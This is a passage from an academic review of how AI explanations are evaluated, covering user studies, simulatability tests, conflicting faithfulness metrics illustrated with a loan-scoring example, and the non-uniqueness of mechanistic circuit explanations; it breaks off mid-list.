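In the test, people given actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than people given placebic ones (p = 0.0025), but their errors were not significantly smaller than those of people given no explanations (p = 0.073). They earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups. Placebic explanations were about as good as none, with the researchers able to rule out a difference of half a year or more between those two groups. Some of the actionable group's advantage might be luck. It already led the placebic group by 0.41 years in practice, compared with 0.53 in the test, either because the explanations helped quickly or because its members happened to be better at the task.

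Satisfaction did not reflect the difference in performance. Both groups with an agent were about equally satisfied with it, and the researchers could rule out a difference of half a point or more on a seven-point scale. This is a good reason not to choose explanations by satisfaction with the agent. But two of the three statements behind that rating were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration, and people can enjoy an agent without learning anything from it. Participants also rated whether the explanations had helped them understand. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.091), but the researchers could not show that they were equivalent either.

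### The case for ratings

The same experiment provides some support for using ratings. Participants who thought the explanations had helped them understand tended to make smaller errors in the test (r = −0.32), as did those who thought the practice had prepared them well (r = −0.39). Shymanski and colleagues suggest that people gave higher ratings because they had done well, regardless of which explanations they had received. This is plausible, because participants saw their errors and bonuses before they filled in the survey. Developers who want to use ratings to predict performance should therefore collect them before people know their results.

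Ratings are more useful for finding explanations that their audience doesn't accept or understand. Such explanations don't help users, however accurate they are. Psychologism strengthens the case for ratings, since it implies that a metric that never involves people omits part of what it should measure.

But ratings record only whether people feel they understand, while the version of psychologism that survives Hempel's dilemma is about an ability. That version therefore gives researchers a reason to test people's understanding rather than trust their ratings. Ratings can also mislead developers. Nauta and colleagues report the objection that user studies favour simple explanations close to what people already expect over methods that reflect the network more accurately.

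### Predicting the model's behaviour

A common way to test understanding is to ask people to predict what the model will do. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes two versions. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person changes a feature to get a different output. Other researchers use the second term for predicting the output after someone else has changed the input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out such a test in two phases:

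ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

The predictor P, which can be a person or a language model, sees an input x, the output y of the model being explained, and a new input x′. P predicts the model's output for x′ twice, first without the explanation e (ŷ₁) and then with it (ŷ₂). The explanation has helped if ŷ₂ matches the model's actual output for x′ more often than ŷ₁ does.

Suppose someone reads a letter saying that a lender declined a loan application "mainly because of a past late payment and a large number of recent credit checks", then has to predict the decision on the same application without the late payment. They may wrongly predict an approval. The letter contains nothing false, but it could make their prediction less accurate than a guess.

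Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used a two-phase test to compare how well people felt they understood GPT-4 with how well they could predict its answers. They showed 28 people GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions that require some reasoning, and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions of the questions. With GPT-4's explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Participants did best when an explanation contained a rule they could apply to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction.

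Studies that use language models as the predictors disagree about how much self-explanations help. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they improved predictions for every model it evaluated, and found evidence that a model's own explanations contain information that an outside observer does not have. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that explanations from two Qwen models did not help the predictors. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A strong predictor can do well without the explanation, so a bad explanation can lower its accuracy more.

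Researchers have also used prediction to test whether more faithful explanations produce more understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on a single peak or valley, which was hard to distinguish from the other bumps. As the explanation, a heatmap highlighted a region of the line, and the researchers controlled how much of that region overlapped with the peak or valley that determined the class. Each participant practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's decisions for 20 more.

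| Overlap with the correct region | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | Participants who later described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People were significantly less accurate when explanations were 70% or 55% faithful than when they were 100% faithful. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and the researchers could rule out a drop in accuracy of ten percentage points or more between 70% and 55%. So when a metric scores one poor explanation above another, the difference may be real but have little effect on users. Even perfectly faithful explanations helped only some people, while others stayed close to chance.

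Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern, so prediction does not test everything we might mean by understanding. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their own accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. This makes ratings hard to rely on in practice, because developers usually collect them without knowing whether the explanations are correct.

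### Relying on a system at the right times

Many users can see a system's output, so they need to decide whether to follow it rather than predict it. A good explanation would help them follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, but average accuracy can hide a failure to do this. Suppose loan officers decide 100 applications with a model that gives correct advice on 80 of them, and convincing explanations make the officers follow its advice more often.

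| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| With explanations | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76 |

The officers make more correct decisions with the explanations, but they catch only four of the model's mistakes, compared with ten without them. If the lender employs the officers mainly to catch mistakes, the explanations have made them worse at their job. A study of reliance therefore has to report results separately for correct and wrong advice.

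Baer and colleagues review experiments with mixed results. In several, explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not it was right, while in others, explanations made them rely less on wrong advice. Trust is also an unreliable guide to an explanation's quality. Some studies found that even incorrect explanations increased trust, while others found that nonsensical or inaccurate ones could reduce it.

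Incorrect explanations can also do direct harm. In an experiment by Morrison and colleagues, people identified birds with an AI system's help, and incorrect explanations made them less accurate, especially the non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues found a similar effect when people classified architectural styles. Those who had seen incorrect explanations also did worse when they later classified buildings without the AI.

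## Do the metrics of faithfulness measure the same thing?

People's ratings are a poor guide to which explanations are correct, so researchers also use metrics of faithfulness, but these often rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Measurement error is one possible reason. The loan model is useful for testing this because its scores can be calculated exactly, so if two metrics conflict there, noise and small samples are not the cause.

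### Removing features or keeping them

In 2020, Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed comprehensiveness together with a second metric for rationales, sufficiency. Let s be the model's score for the output, x the input, and R the set of features that the rationale names:

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the tester removes the named features, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the tester keeps only the named features. Here a low value is good, because the named features then support the output almost as well as the whole input does. DeYoung and colleagues deleted words from texts and used the model's probability for its original answer as the score. In the loan example, the tester can use the applicant's score and remove a feature by setting it to 0, the reference applicant's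 value.

| Rationale | Score without these features | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Score with only these features | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history, delinquency | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Short history, inquiries | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Delinquency, inquiries | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Short history, high utilisation | 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

"Short history and delinquency" is a better rationale than "delinquency and inquiries" by comprehensiveness but a worse one by sufficiency. Both results are correct, because a short history adds 4 points only in combination with high utilisation. The comprehensiveness test removes the short history, which loses those points. The sufficiency test keeps the short history but removes the high utilisation, so the short history adds nothing.

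The reversal comes entirely from this interaction. If each feature added a fixed number of points regardless of the others, the two metrics would always add up to the applicant's total score, so the rationale with the highest comprehensiveness would also have the lowest sufficiency value. The conflict also disappears if the tester looks at the decision instead of the score. Removing any of the four pairs in the table turns the denial into an approval, and no pair is enough for a denial by itself, so all four rationales tie on both tests.

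### Predicting changes in the score

A feature attribution contains numbers, so a tester can check whether they predict how the score changes. Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced a metric for this in 2019, called infidelity:

infidelity(φ) = E[(φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is a perturbation, the amount the tester subtracts from each feature. The product φ · I multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and adds up the results, which gives the predicted fall in the score. The expression in square brackets is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so a low value is good. The average depends on the tester's choice of perturbations.

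The Shapley attributions for the loan are 2 for short history, 2 for high utilisation, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. Alternatively, the tester can remove each feature on its own and attribute to it the resulting fall in the score, which gives 4, 4, 3 and 2.5.

| What the tester removes | Infidelity of the Shapley attributions | Infidelity of the single-removal effects |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, chosen at random | 2 | 0 |
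| Each feature with a probability of one half | 2 | 4 |
| All four features | 0 | 16 |

When the tester removes one feature, the Shapley attributions are wrong by 2 points for history and utilisation and right for the other two features, so the average squared error is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2. When the tester removes all four, the Shapley attributions correctly predict a fall of 9.5. The single-removal effects predict 13.5 because they count the joint effect twice, so their squared error is 4² = 16. Two researchers could therefore both measure infidelity and reach opposite conclusions about which attributions are more faithful.

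No attribution could score 0 in the middle row, because it would have to give history and utilisation 4 points each but only 4 points combined.

Both attributions are correct, but they describe different things. The single-removal effects show what would happen if one entry in the applicant's record changed, while the Shapley attributions divide the whole difference between this applicant and the reference applicant. Wang and Wang describe a similar contrast in linear models. The gradient method gives a pixel's weight, which is how sensitive the output is to that pixel. Other methods give the weight times the pixel's value, which is how much the pixel contributes to the output. Wang and Wang argue that a metric can fairly evaluate an explanation only if the two have compatible goals.

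Shanklin and colleagues built a model in which all three metrics conflict at once. The model has four yes/no features, and an input with all four scores 20. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the rationale consists of the two features with the largest attributions.

| Attributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
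| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each of the three explanations ranks first on a different metric. The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

### How often the metrics disagree in practice

Constructed examples prove that metrics can conflict, but not that they often do. People need metrics in practice because explanation methods conflict. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled two explanations of a loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial and one in which it counted against the denial. In a separate study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations. In 86% of their responses about how to resolve disagreements, they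 either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Krishna and colleagues wanted better metrics to help such people choose.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) had already found the same problem in metrics. It examined a network that sorted 10,000 small photographs into ten classes, and scored maps from four saliency methods along with the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. One of its metrics replaces pixels one after another and averages the fall in the network's score. The score should fall quickly if the tester starts with the pixels that the map marks as most important, and slowly if the tester starts with the least important ones.

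These two tests gave opposite rankings, although they sound like halves of one test. When the tester started with the least important pixels, the edge detector was among the best methods, and a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient came last. When the tester started with the most important pixels and replaced them with the average colour, that gradient method did best. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the edge detector did well because it gives low importance to large areas of a single colour, and replacing these with the average colour removes little that helps to identify the object.

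Tomsett and colleagues also tested whether a metric ranks the saliency methods in the same order for every photograph. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. Their highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. This result is harder to interpret than the reversal, because one method may explain some photographs better than others. An accurate metric should then rank the methods differently across photographs.

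Other studies from this period found similar conflicts. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang) found that metrics for language models differed in which explanations they rated as more faithful. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) compared three explanation methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits. One faithfulness metric ranked the simple gradient method first, and another ranked it last.

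Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three metrics on five tabular datasets of the kind that banks use. Two of the metrics alter important features and measure the effect on the model. The third, bottleneck distance, measures how much a method's explanations resemble those of other methods. Barr and colleagues found little consensus among the metrics. But the two that alter features ranked the same three explanations highest, in the same order, for all five datasets, although their full rankings differed. Bottleneck distance usually gave a different top three. It is a doubtful measure of faithfulness in any case because, as Barr and colleagues recognise, a bad explanation can resemble many other bad ones.

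More recent studies find partial agreement at best. In *DocXEval* (2026), which covers models that interpret documents, one metric correlated with others at about 0.5 to 0.65, but infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with the rest. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a metric that turns an explanation into a predictor and tests that predictor on new data. The study ranked four explanation methods in each of 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split. On average, the new metric's rankings correlated at 0.45 with those of faithfulness correlation, an older metric, and at 0.43 with those of infidelity.

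The new metric comes with a second number that measures how well even the best simple sum of feature effects could describe the model. With this number, we can tell a bad attribution from a model that no attribution describes well, which is useful when two features interact, as in the loan example.

Explanations in words have the same problem. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two tests of faithfulness to explanations from four language models. On one set of questions, the tests gave different results for 48% of the explanations on average, and for between 36% and 54% for individual models. Two unrelated tests that each passed half of the explanations would differ on 50% of them. Part of the difference arose because one test was more lenient. On average, 104 explanations per model passed only that test, and 46 passed only the other.

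### Inputs unlike anything the model has seen

Most of these metrics require the tester to remove features, and for most models there is no obvious way to do it. To remove a pixel, for example, the tester can give it the average colour, give it a random colour or blur it. Tomsett and colleagues removed the same pixels but replaced them in two different ways. The two resulting versions of one metric had correlations of between 0.58 and 0.77 for the four saliency methods, and they ranked different methods as best.

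More seriously, removal can make an input so unnatural that the score falls for that reason alone. A network trained only on ordinary photographs has not been trained to handle one full of grey dots. This may be why masking pixels in a random order hurt Wang and Wang's classifier more than masking them in Grad-CAM's order, since scattered holes may disrupt a picture more than one solid patch.

A tester who changes one field at a time can also easily create impossible records about people, such as an applicant who has never had credit but has missed a credit payment. The loan formula defines a score for every combination of fields, but a network trained on real applicants may give impossible combinations almost any score.

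Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem in 2019 with a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the supposedly important pixels from all the training images and trains a new network on what remains. The altered images are familiar to the new network, so a fall in accuracy means that the missing pixels contained useful information. But the new network may rely on different evidence from the original one. If two features contain the same information and the original network used only one of them, the new network can switch to the other without losing accuracy, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the original did not need the feature it used. ROAR also scores only a method as a whole, not a single explanation, and it takes a lot of computing power.

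Settings that seem minor can matter as much as the choice of metric. Barr and colleagues tested explanations of a spam filter with 57 features by adding random noise to the most important features. Of the five versions of the explanations they compared, one did best when they altered up to 11 features, another when they altered 12 to 41, and a third when they altered more. With one kind of noise, a random explanation beat a real one. People can even design explanations that exploit such weaknesses. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately wrong saliency map called Fake-CAM that outscored leading methods on existing metrics.

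### Eight metrics in one form

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement has a different source. To find it, they rewrite the metrics in one general form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

faithfulness(e) = A[ℓ(ω)], where ω is drawn from ν

In this formula, e is the explanation. The other symbols stand for three choices that a tester has to make:

- **Comparisons (ν):** which altered inputs to compare with the original. Each comparison is an ω.
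- **Assessment (ℓ):** which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- **Aggregation (A):** how to combine the results of all the comparisons into one number.

Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, the input without the named features. The assessment is the fall in the score, and there is nothing to aggregate. Infidelity uses random perturbations as its comparisons. The assessment is the squared error, negated so that higher is better, and the aggregation is the average.

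Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics this way and prove that each new version ranks every pair of explanations as the original does. The metrics fall into three groups.

| Group | Metric | What the tester alters | What counts in the explanation's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Features, by amounts from a chosen distribution | The attributions predict the change in the score |
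| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all of one size | Sets with larger total attributions produce larger falls |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | The named features | The score falls |
| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | The top-ranked features, a few more at each step | The score falls quickly |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | The top-ranked features, by adding noise | The score changes a lot in either direction |
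| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Everything except the named features | The score stays high |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion | A blurred image, by restoring the top-ranked pixels | The score recovers quickly |
| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Everything except the top-ranked features, by adding noise | The score hardly changes |

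Faithfulness correlation combines its comparisons with a correlation, and the other seven metrics average theirs. ROAR does not fit the form because it changes the model as well as the input.

The table helps explain some of the conflicts. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency belong to different groups because comprehensiveness concerns what the score depends on, while sufficiency concerns what is enough to support it. Tomsett and colleagues' reversal has a similar source, since replacing the most important pixels first tests whether the score depends on them, while replacing the least important first tests whether the remaining pixels are enough to support it.

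### Rival concepts, different claims or bad measurement

According to Shanklin and colleagues, faithfulness is a single requirement that nobody has fully specified. It requires an explanation to make an accurate claim about the model's behaviour, but it does not determine what the claim is. A rationale or an attribution is neither accurate nor inaccurate until someone specifies what it claims. An attribution, for example, could predict how the score will change, rank the features, or only select the top few. Each metric tests one of these claims.

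The loan calculations are exact, so measurement error can't explain why comprehensiveness and sufficiency conflict there. Measurement error still matters in practice, and whether a problem counts as one of error or of specification depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose someone covers a dog in a photograph with a grey patch and records the network's response. This measures exactly how the network responds to the grey patch, but it may be a bad estimate of how the network would respond to a natural photograph of the same scene without the dog. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as what to put in place of a removed feature, could be treated as a matter of either error or specification.

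Shanklin and colleagues' case against rival concepts is weaker. They point out that in all eight reconstructions, the model's scores on the original and altered inputs determine whether the explanation is accurate. But the framework admits only metrics that use no other information about the model, so the agreement partly results from how they chose their sample. A metric that required the explanation to match the network's internal steps could not appear in the table. They limit their conclusion to rationales and feature attributions, and even there it covers only tests of the model's behaviour.

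The argument from unclear claims is more convincing because it does not depend on the choice of metrics. It works best for rationales, which are only lists. Someone could reply that a Shapley attribution already makes a definite claim, since the method has an exact definition. An attribution of 2 for high utilisation would then be faithful whenever the arithmetic is right, and infidelity would be irrelevant. But few applicants who read that utilisation counted for 2 points would take this to mean an average over every possible order of switching features. It is still unclear what claim people take from the explanation, and they will act on that claim rather than on the formal definition.

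A sentence such as "with lower utilisation, we would have approved the loan" leaves much less open to interpretation than a bare list of features. If the diagnosis is right, metrics should conflict less over explanations that spell out their claims. Researchers could test this by showing that two metrics conflict over a bare list, rewriting the list as an explicit claim about dependence, and asking testers which metric now applies. If the testers agreed, the metrics had conflicted because the list didn't specify its claim. If they still disagreed despite knowing all the scores, rival concepts would be a more plausible cause.

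Shanklin and colleagues' diagnosis helps monists, because it allows sound metrics to conflict even if there is only one concept of explanation. This removes one reason to believe pluralism, but doesn't refute it.

*DeepFaith* (2025) draws a different lesson from the similarities among metrics. It puts ten of them into one framework and derives a single objective for the most faithful explanation, which it treats as a substitute for knowing the true one. A single objective is convenient for training a system to produce explanations, but if the metrics test different claims, the best compromise may not be ideal for anyone. In the loan model, delinquency and inquiries have the best sufficiency of any pair, but delinquency with either short history or high utilisation has the best comprehensiveness. No pair is best on both, so any combination of the two metrics has to trade one against the other,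 and the formula can't determine how much.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several metrics, treating none as authoritative, and reporting where they disagree. This is better than reporting only the most flattering result, but conflicting scores are hard to use unless the researcher explains which claim each metric tests. A majority vote among the metrics would be worse, because adding two more tests of dependence could change the winner without adding evidence about whether the named features are enough.

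### Checking the metrics without the right answer

Even after a tester has chosen a claim, it can be hard to tell whether a metric tests it well. Hedström and colleagues argue that without a true explanation for comparison, researchers can study only a metric's reliability (its consistency), not its construct validity. They propose checking that the metric's results barely change when small changes to the input or the model leave the prediction almost unchanged, and that they change clearly when the prediction is disrupted.

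These checks can expose a bad metric but can't establish that a metric is good. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency could both pass and still give opposite rankings for the loan. Hedström and colleagues are also too pessimistic about simple models, because anyone who knows the loan formula can check directly whether a claim about it is true. Barr and colleagues used this advantage in an experiment where they took correct explanations of a simple model and assigned more and more of them to the wrong inputs. A good metric's scores should get steadily worse, but only one of their three metrics did so throughout. Scores from the metric based on adding noise to important features sometimes improved as the explanations became less accurate.

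### Accurate about the model but misleading about the world

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) argues that researchers usually invent an explanation method first and look for uses afterwards, without defining the problem it should solve. It also argues that faithfulness metrics can't make up for this, because they have the same blind spots as the methods.

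Their simplest example has two features. The model has to predict a target Y, and X₂ has no statistical relationship with Y:

X₁ = Y − X₂

prediction = X₁ + X₂ = Y

The model always predicts Y correctly. If Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, then X₁ is −2 and the prediction is −2 + 3 = 1. If a tester sets X₂ to 0, the prediction becomes −2 instead of 1. X₂ is therefore important by a removal test, even though X₂ alone gives no information about Y. The model uses X₂ only to cancel the part of X₁ that is unrelated to Y. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

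Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a model may use a patient's age to judge whether their blood pressure is unusual. An explanation that lists age as important could then mislead a doctor into thinking that age is a risk factor for the disease.

To rule out this mistake, Haufe and colleagues propose the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the target. They report that Shapley values, counterfactual explanations and several other popular methods can fail this test. The problem occurs even with simple models, such as the one in their example, which only adds two numbers.

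Removal tests can still be right about the model in this example, since the prediction does depend on the value entered for X₂. It also seems natural to say that the medical model uses age to interpret blood pressure. Someone who wants to know what affects the output should therefore hear about age, but it is a mistake to treat age's effect on the output as information about the disease. Haufe and colleagues partly agree, since they say that faithfulness is not enough for finding new scientific relationships or choosing treatments. But they also question whether a model that cancels out a feature "uses" it at all.

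Even a what-if question about this model has two answers. Editing only the entry for X₂ changes the prediction, but when X₂ changes in the world, X₁ changes with it and the prediction stays the same. A faithfulness metric that alters one entry at a time tests only the first kind of change, while a patient or loan applicant who wants to change their situation usually needs to know the effect of the second.

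Haufe and colleagues therefore expect several notions of correctness, one for each kind of information that people need. A regulator may ask whether a hiring model is unfairly influenced by a protected attribute such as sex. A doctor may ask whether a model relies on features with no biological relevance. A developer may only want to know which features the model uses, so they can drop the rest. Haufe and colleagues doubt that one explanation could answer all three questions. This is a stronger form of plurality than Shanklin and colleagues defend, because some of the relevant facts are about the data or the world rather than the model's scores. But a monist can still say that the explanations are of different things, since why a model predicted a disease is a different question from why the patient has it.

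Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the problem before they build the method. They propose six steps:

1. Find out what information people need for a particular use.
2. Turn this into a formal problem with precise requirements.
3. Design a method to solve that problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test it on data for which the correct answer is known.
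6. Improve other qualities, such as how stable the explanations are.

Defining a problem formally can show that it is harder than it looks. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues defined the task of finding the smallest set of real-world changes that would give someone a better decision, and showed that solving it in general requires complete knowledge of how the relevant features cause one another. Observational data alone can't provide that knowledge. A lender therefore needs some knowledge of these causes, in addition to its model, before it can promise applicants reliable advice.

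For the fifth step, researchers can create data in which they know which features are related to the target. In one study, they added artificial lesions to brain scans and checked whether explanations highlighted them. This is a good test of the statistical association property but a less certain test of faithfulness, because, as Hedström and colleagues point out, a network may not use the features that the designers expected. An explanation that doesn't highlight the lesion may still be faithful if the network didn't use the lesion.

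Researchers can prove that a method satisfies a definition, but they can't prove that the definition captures what a doctor or regulator wanted to know. Haufe and colleagues recommend that people from different professions agree on the definition.

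## Can a neural network have more than one correct mechanistic explanation?

A mechanistic explanation can distinguish between networks whose scores match for every applicant but that compute those scores differently. Exhaustive searches of small networks have found thousands of explanations that pass the tests used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that produces these explanations. Researchers in the field still often write about "the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one.

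### Swapping values inside a network

Suppose two lenders have networks that both compute the loan score exactly. The networks treat delinquency and inquiries in the same way, but use different units for the joint effect of a short history (H) and high utilisation (U):

Network 1: J = max(0, H + U − 1), which adds 4 × J to the score

Network 2: P = H and Q = max(0, H − U), which add 4 × P − 4 × Q to the score

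In network 1, J is 1 only if the applicant has both features. Network 2 adds 4 points for any short history and subtracts them if utilisation is low.

A researcher might guess that a network first works out whether the applicant has both features and then adds up the points. To test whether a particular unit carries out the first step, the researcher can use an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on one application, called the source, and record the unit's value.
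2. Run the network on another application, called the base, but set the unit to the recorded value.
3. Make the same swap in the proposed algorithm, by giving the base the source's answer to "does the applicant have both features?"
4. Check whether the network and the algorithm now give the same score.

The source is the denied applicant, who has all four features. The base is an applicant with every feature except high utilisation, who scores 5.5. After the swap, the algorithm gives 9.5, because it now treats the base applicant as having both features. Swapping J in network 1 also gives 9.5. But swapping P in network 2 leaves the score at 5.5, because P is 1 for both applicants.

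Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (1 / n²) × Σ [algorithm's output after the swap = network's output after the swap]

The bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and the sum covers every pair of base and source among n possible inputs. The loan model has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 pairs. J matches the algorithm in all of them. P matches in 160, an accuracy of 62.5%, even though it does not carry out the proposed step, so a middling score is weak evidence.

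If the researcher swaps P and Q together, network 2 also matches the algorithm in all 256 pairs, because P − Q is 1 exactly when the applicant has both features. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) calls this relationship between network and algorithm causal abstraction. In the basic form, the researcher assigns each variable in the algorithm to a separate group of units and gives a rule for translating the units' activity into the variable's values. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if interventions on those units always have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

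Network 2 therefore has two correct mechanistic explanations. One describes how it adds 4 points and takes them away, and the other only describes how it responds to the two features together. They don't conflict, because the second only leaves out details that the first includes. Only the more detailed one distinguishes network 2 from network 1.

### Three tests for a circuit

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers think produces some behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes three standard criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the whole network, C the circuit, and F(X) the performance of a part X after the researcher disables everything outside it.

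- **Faithfulness:** the circuit by itself behaves like the whole network, so F(C) is close to F(M).
- **Completeness:** the two remain alike when the researcher disables any set K of the circuit's components in both, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is always small.
- **Minimality:** every component v matters in some situation, so for some set K of the circuit's other components, |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

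*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of how a faithful circuit can mislead. In a version of it about loans, units A and B both activate when the applicant has a past delinquency, and the network adds 3 points if at least one is active.

| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| B alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

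The circuit with only A is incomplete because disabling A stops it from detecting delinquencies, while the whole network can still detect them with B. The circuit with both units is minimal in the sense defined above, because A matters once B is gone. A researcher who looks for the smallest faithful circuit would choose A or B alone, with no reason to prefer either. Interchange interventions show that choosing only one is a mistake. If the researcher activates A for an applicant with a clean record, the network adds 3 points, but someone who thinks only B matters would predict no change.

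Completeness is hard to check in larger circuits because a circuit with just 20 components has more than a million subsets to disable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the three criteria can conflict, and that algorithms for finding circuits usually satisfy them only approximately.

### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

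They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. On average, they could interpret each circuit's units as logic gates in about 536 ways, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also started from algorithms and looked for units that carry them out. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four gates.

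These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in a similar network, and the list contains only six ways of dividing the units' activity into 0s and 1s. Each appears four times, and the four versions differ only in how a gate would treat combinations of values that no input produces. Some of the remaining variety comes from describing every unit as a logic gate. One unit detects whether both inputs are 1 under one threshold, and whether both are 0 under another. This is possible only if its activity distinguishes between zero, one and two active inputs, so describing it as a counter would cover both interpretations.

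The 85 circuits are different parts of the network, so relabelling cannot merge them. But they only had to reproduce the network's outputs, so some may contain superfluous units. Many of them are also compatible as explanations of what is enough to produce the behaviour, though they conflict as explanations of which part the network actually uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that many incompatible circuits remain even among those that are both faithful and minimal.

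### Circuits in larger models

Researchers cannot try every circuit in a large network, but they can look for cases where more than one is valid. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family built for research. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a language model contains several circuits that share few connections but are all faithful to the same task.

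The number of alternative explanations depends on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models and found that alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The paper also reached completely different conclusions about the same neurons depending on whether it disabled them by setting them to zero or by giving them values from other inputs.

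Some of these circuits may be compatible, with each correct for different examples of the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for different examples of one task.

How much circuits vary also depends on the size of their components. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components are similar across examples of a task, but also across different tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are more specific to a task but vary from example to example. Neither kind provides a stable description of how the model does one particular task.

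### When any algorithm fits

Trained networks often spread information over many units, so researchers may have to combine the units' values to find a variable, such as P − Q in network 2. An alignment map is a reversible rule for re-describing a layer's activity in this way. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation did not match the obvious algorithm unit by unit, but did match it after a rotation, which is a simple linear map.

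Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the map, this method is trivial. Any algorithm that solves a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Every layer can lead to every possible output.
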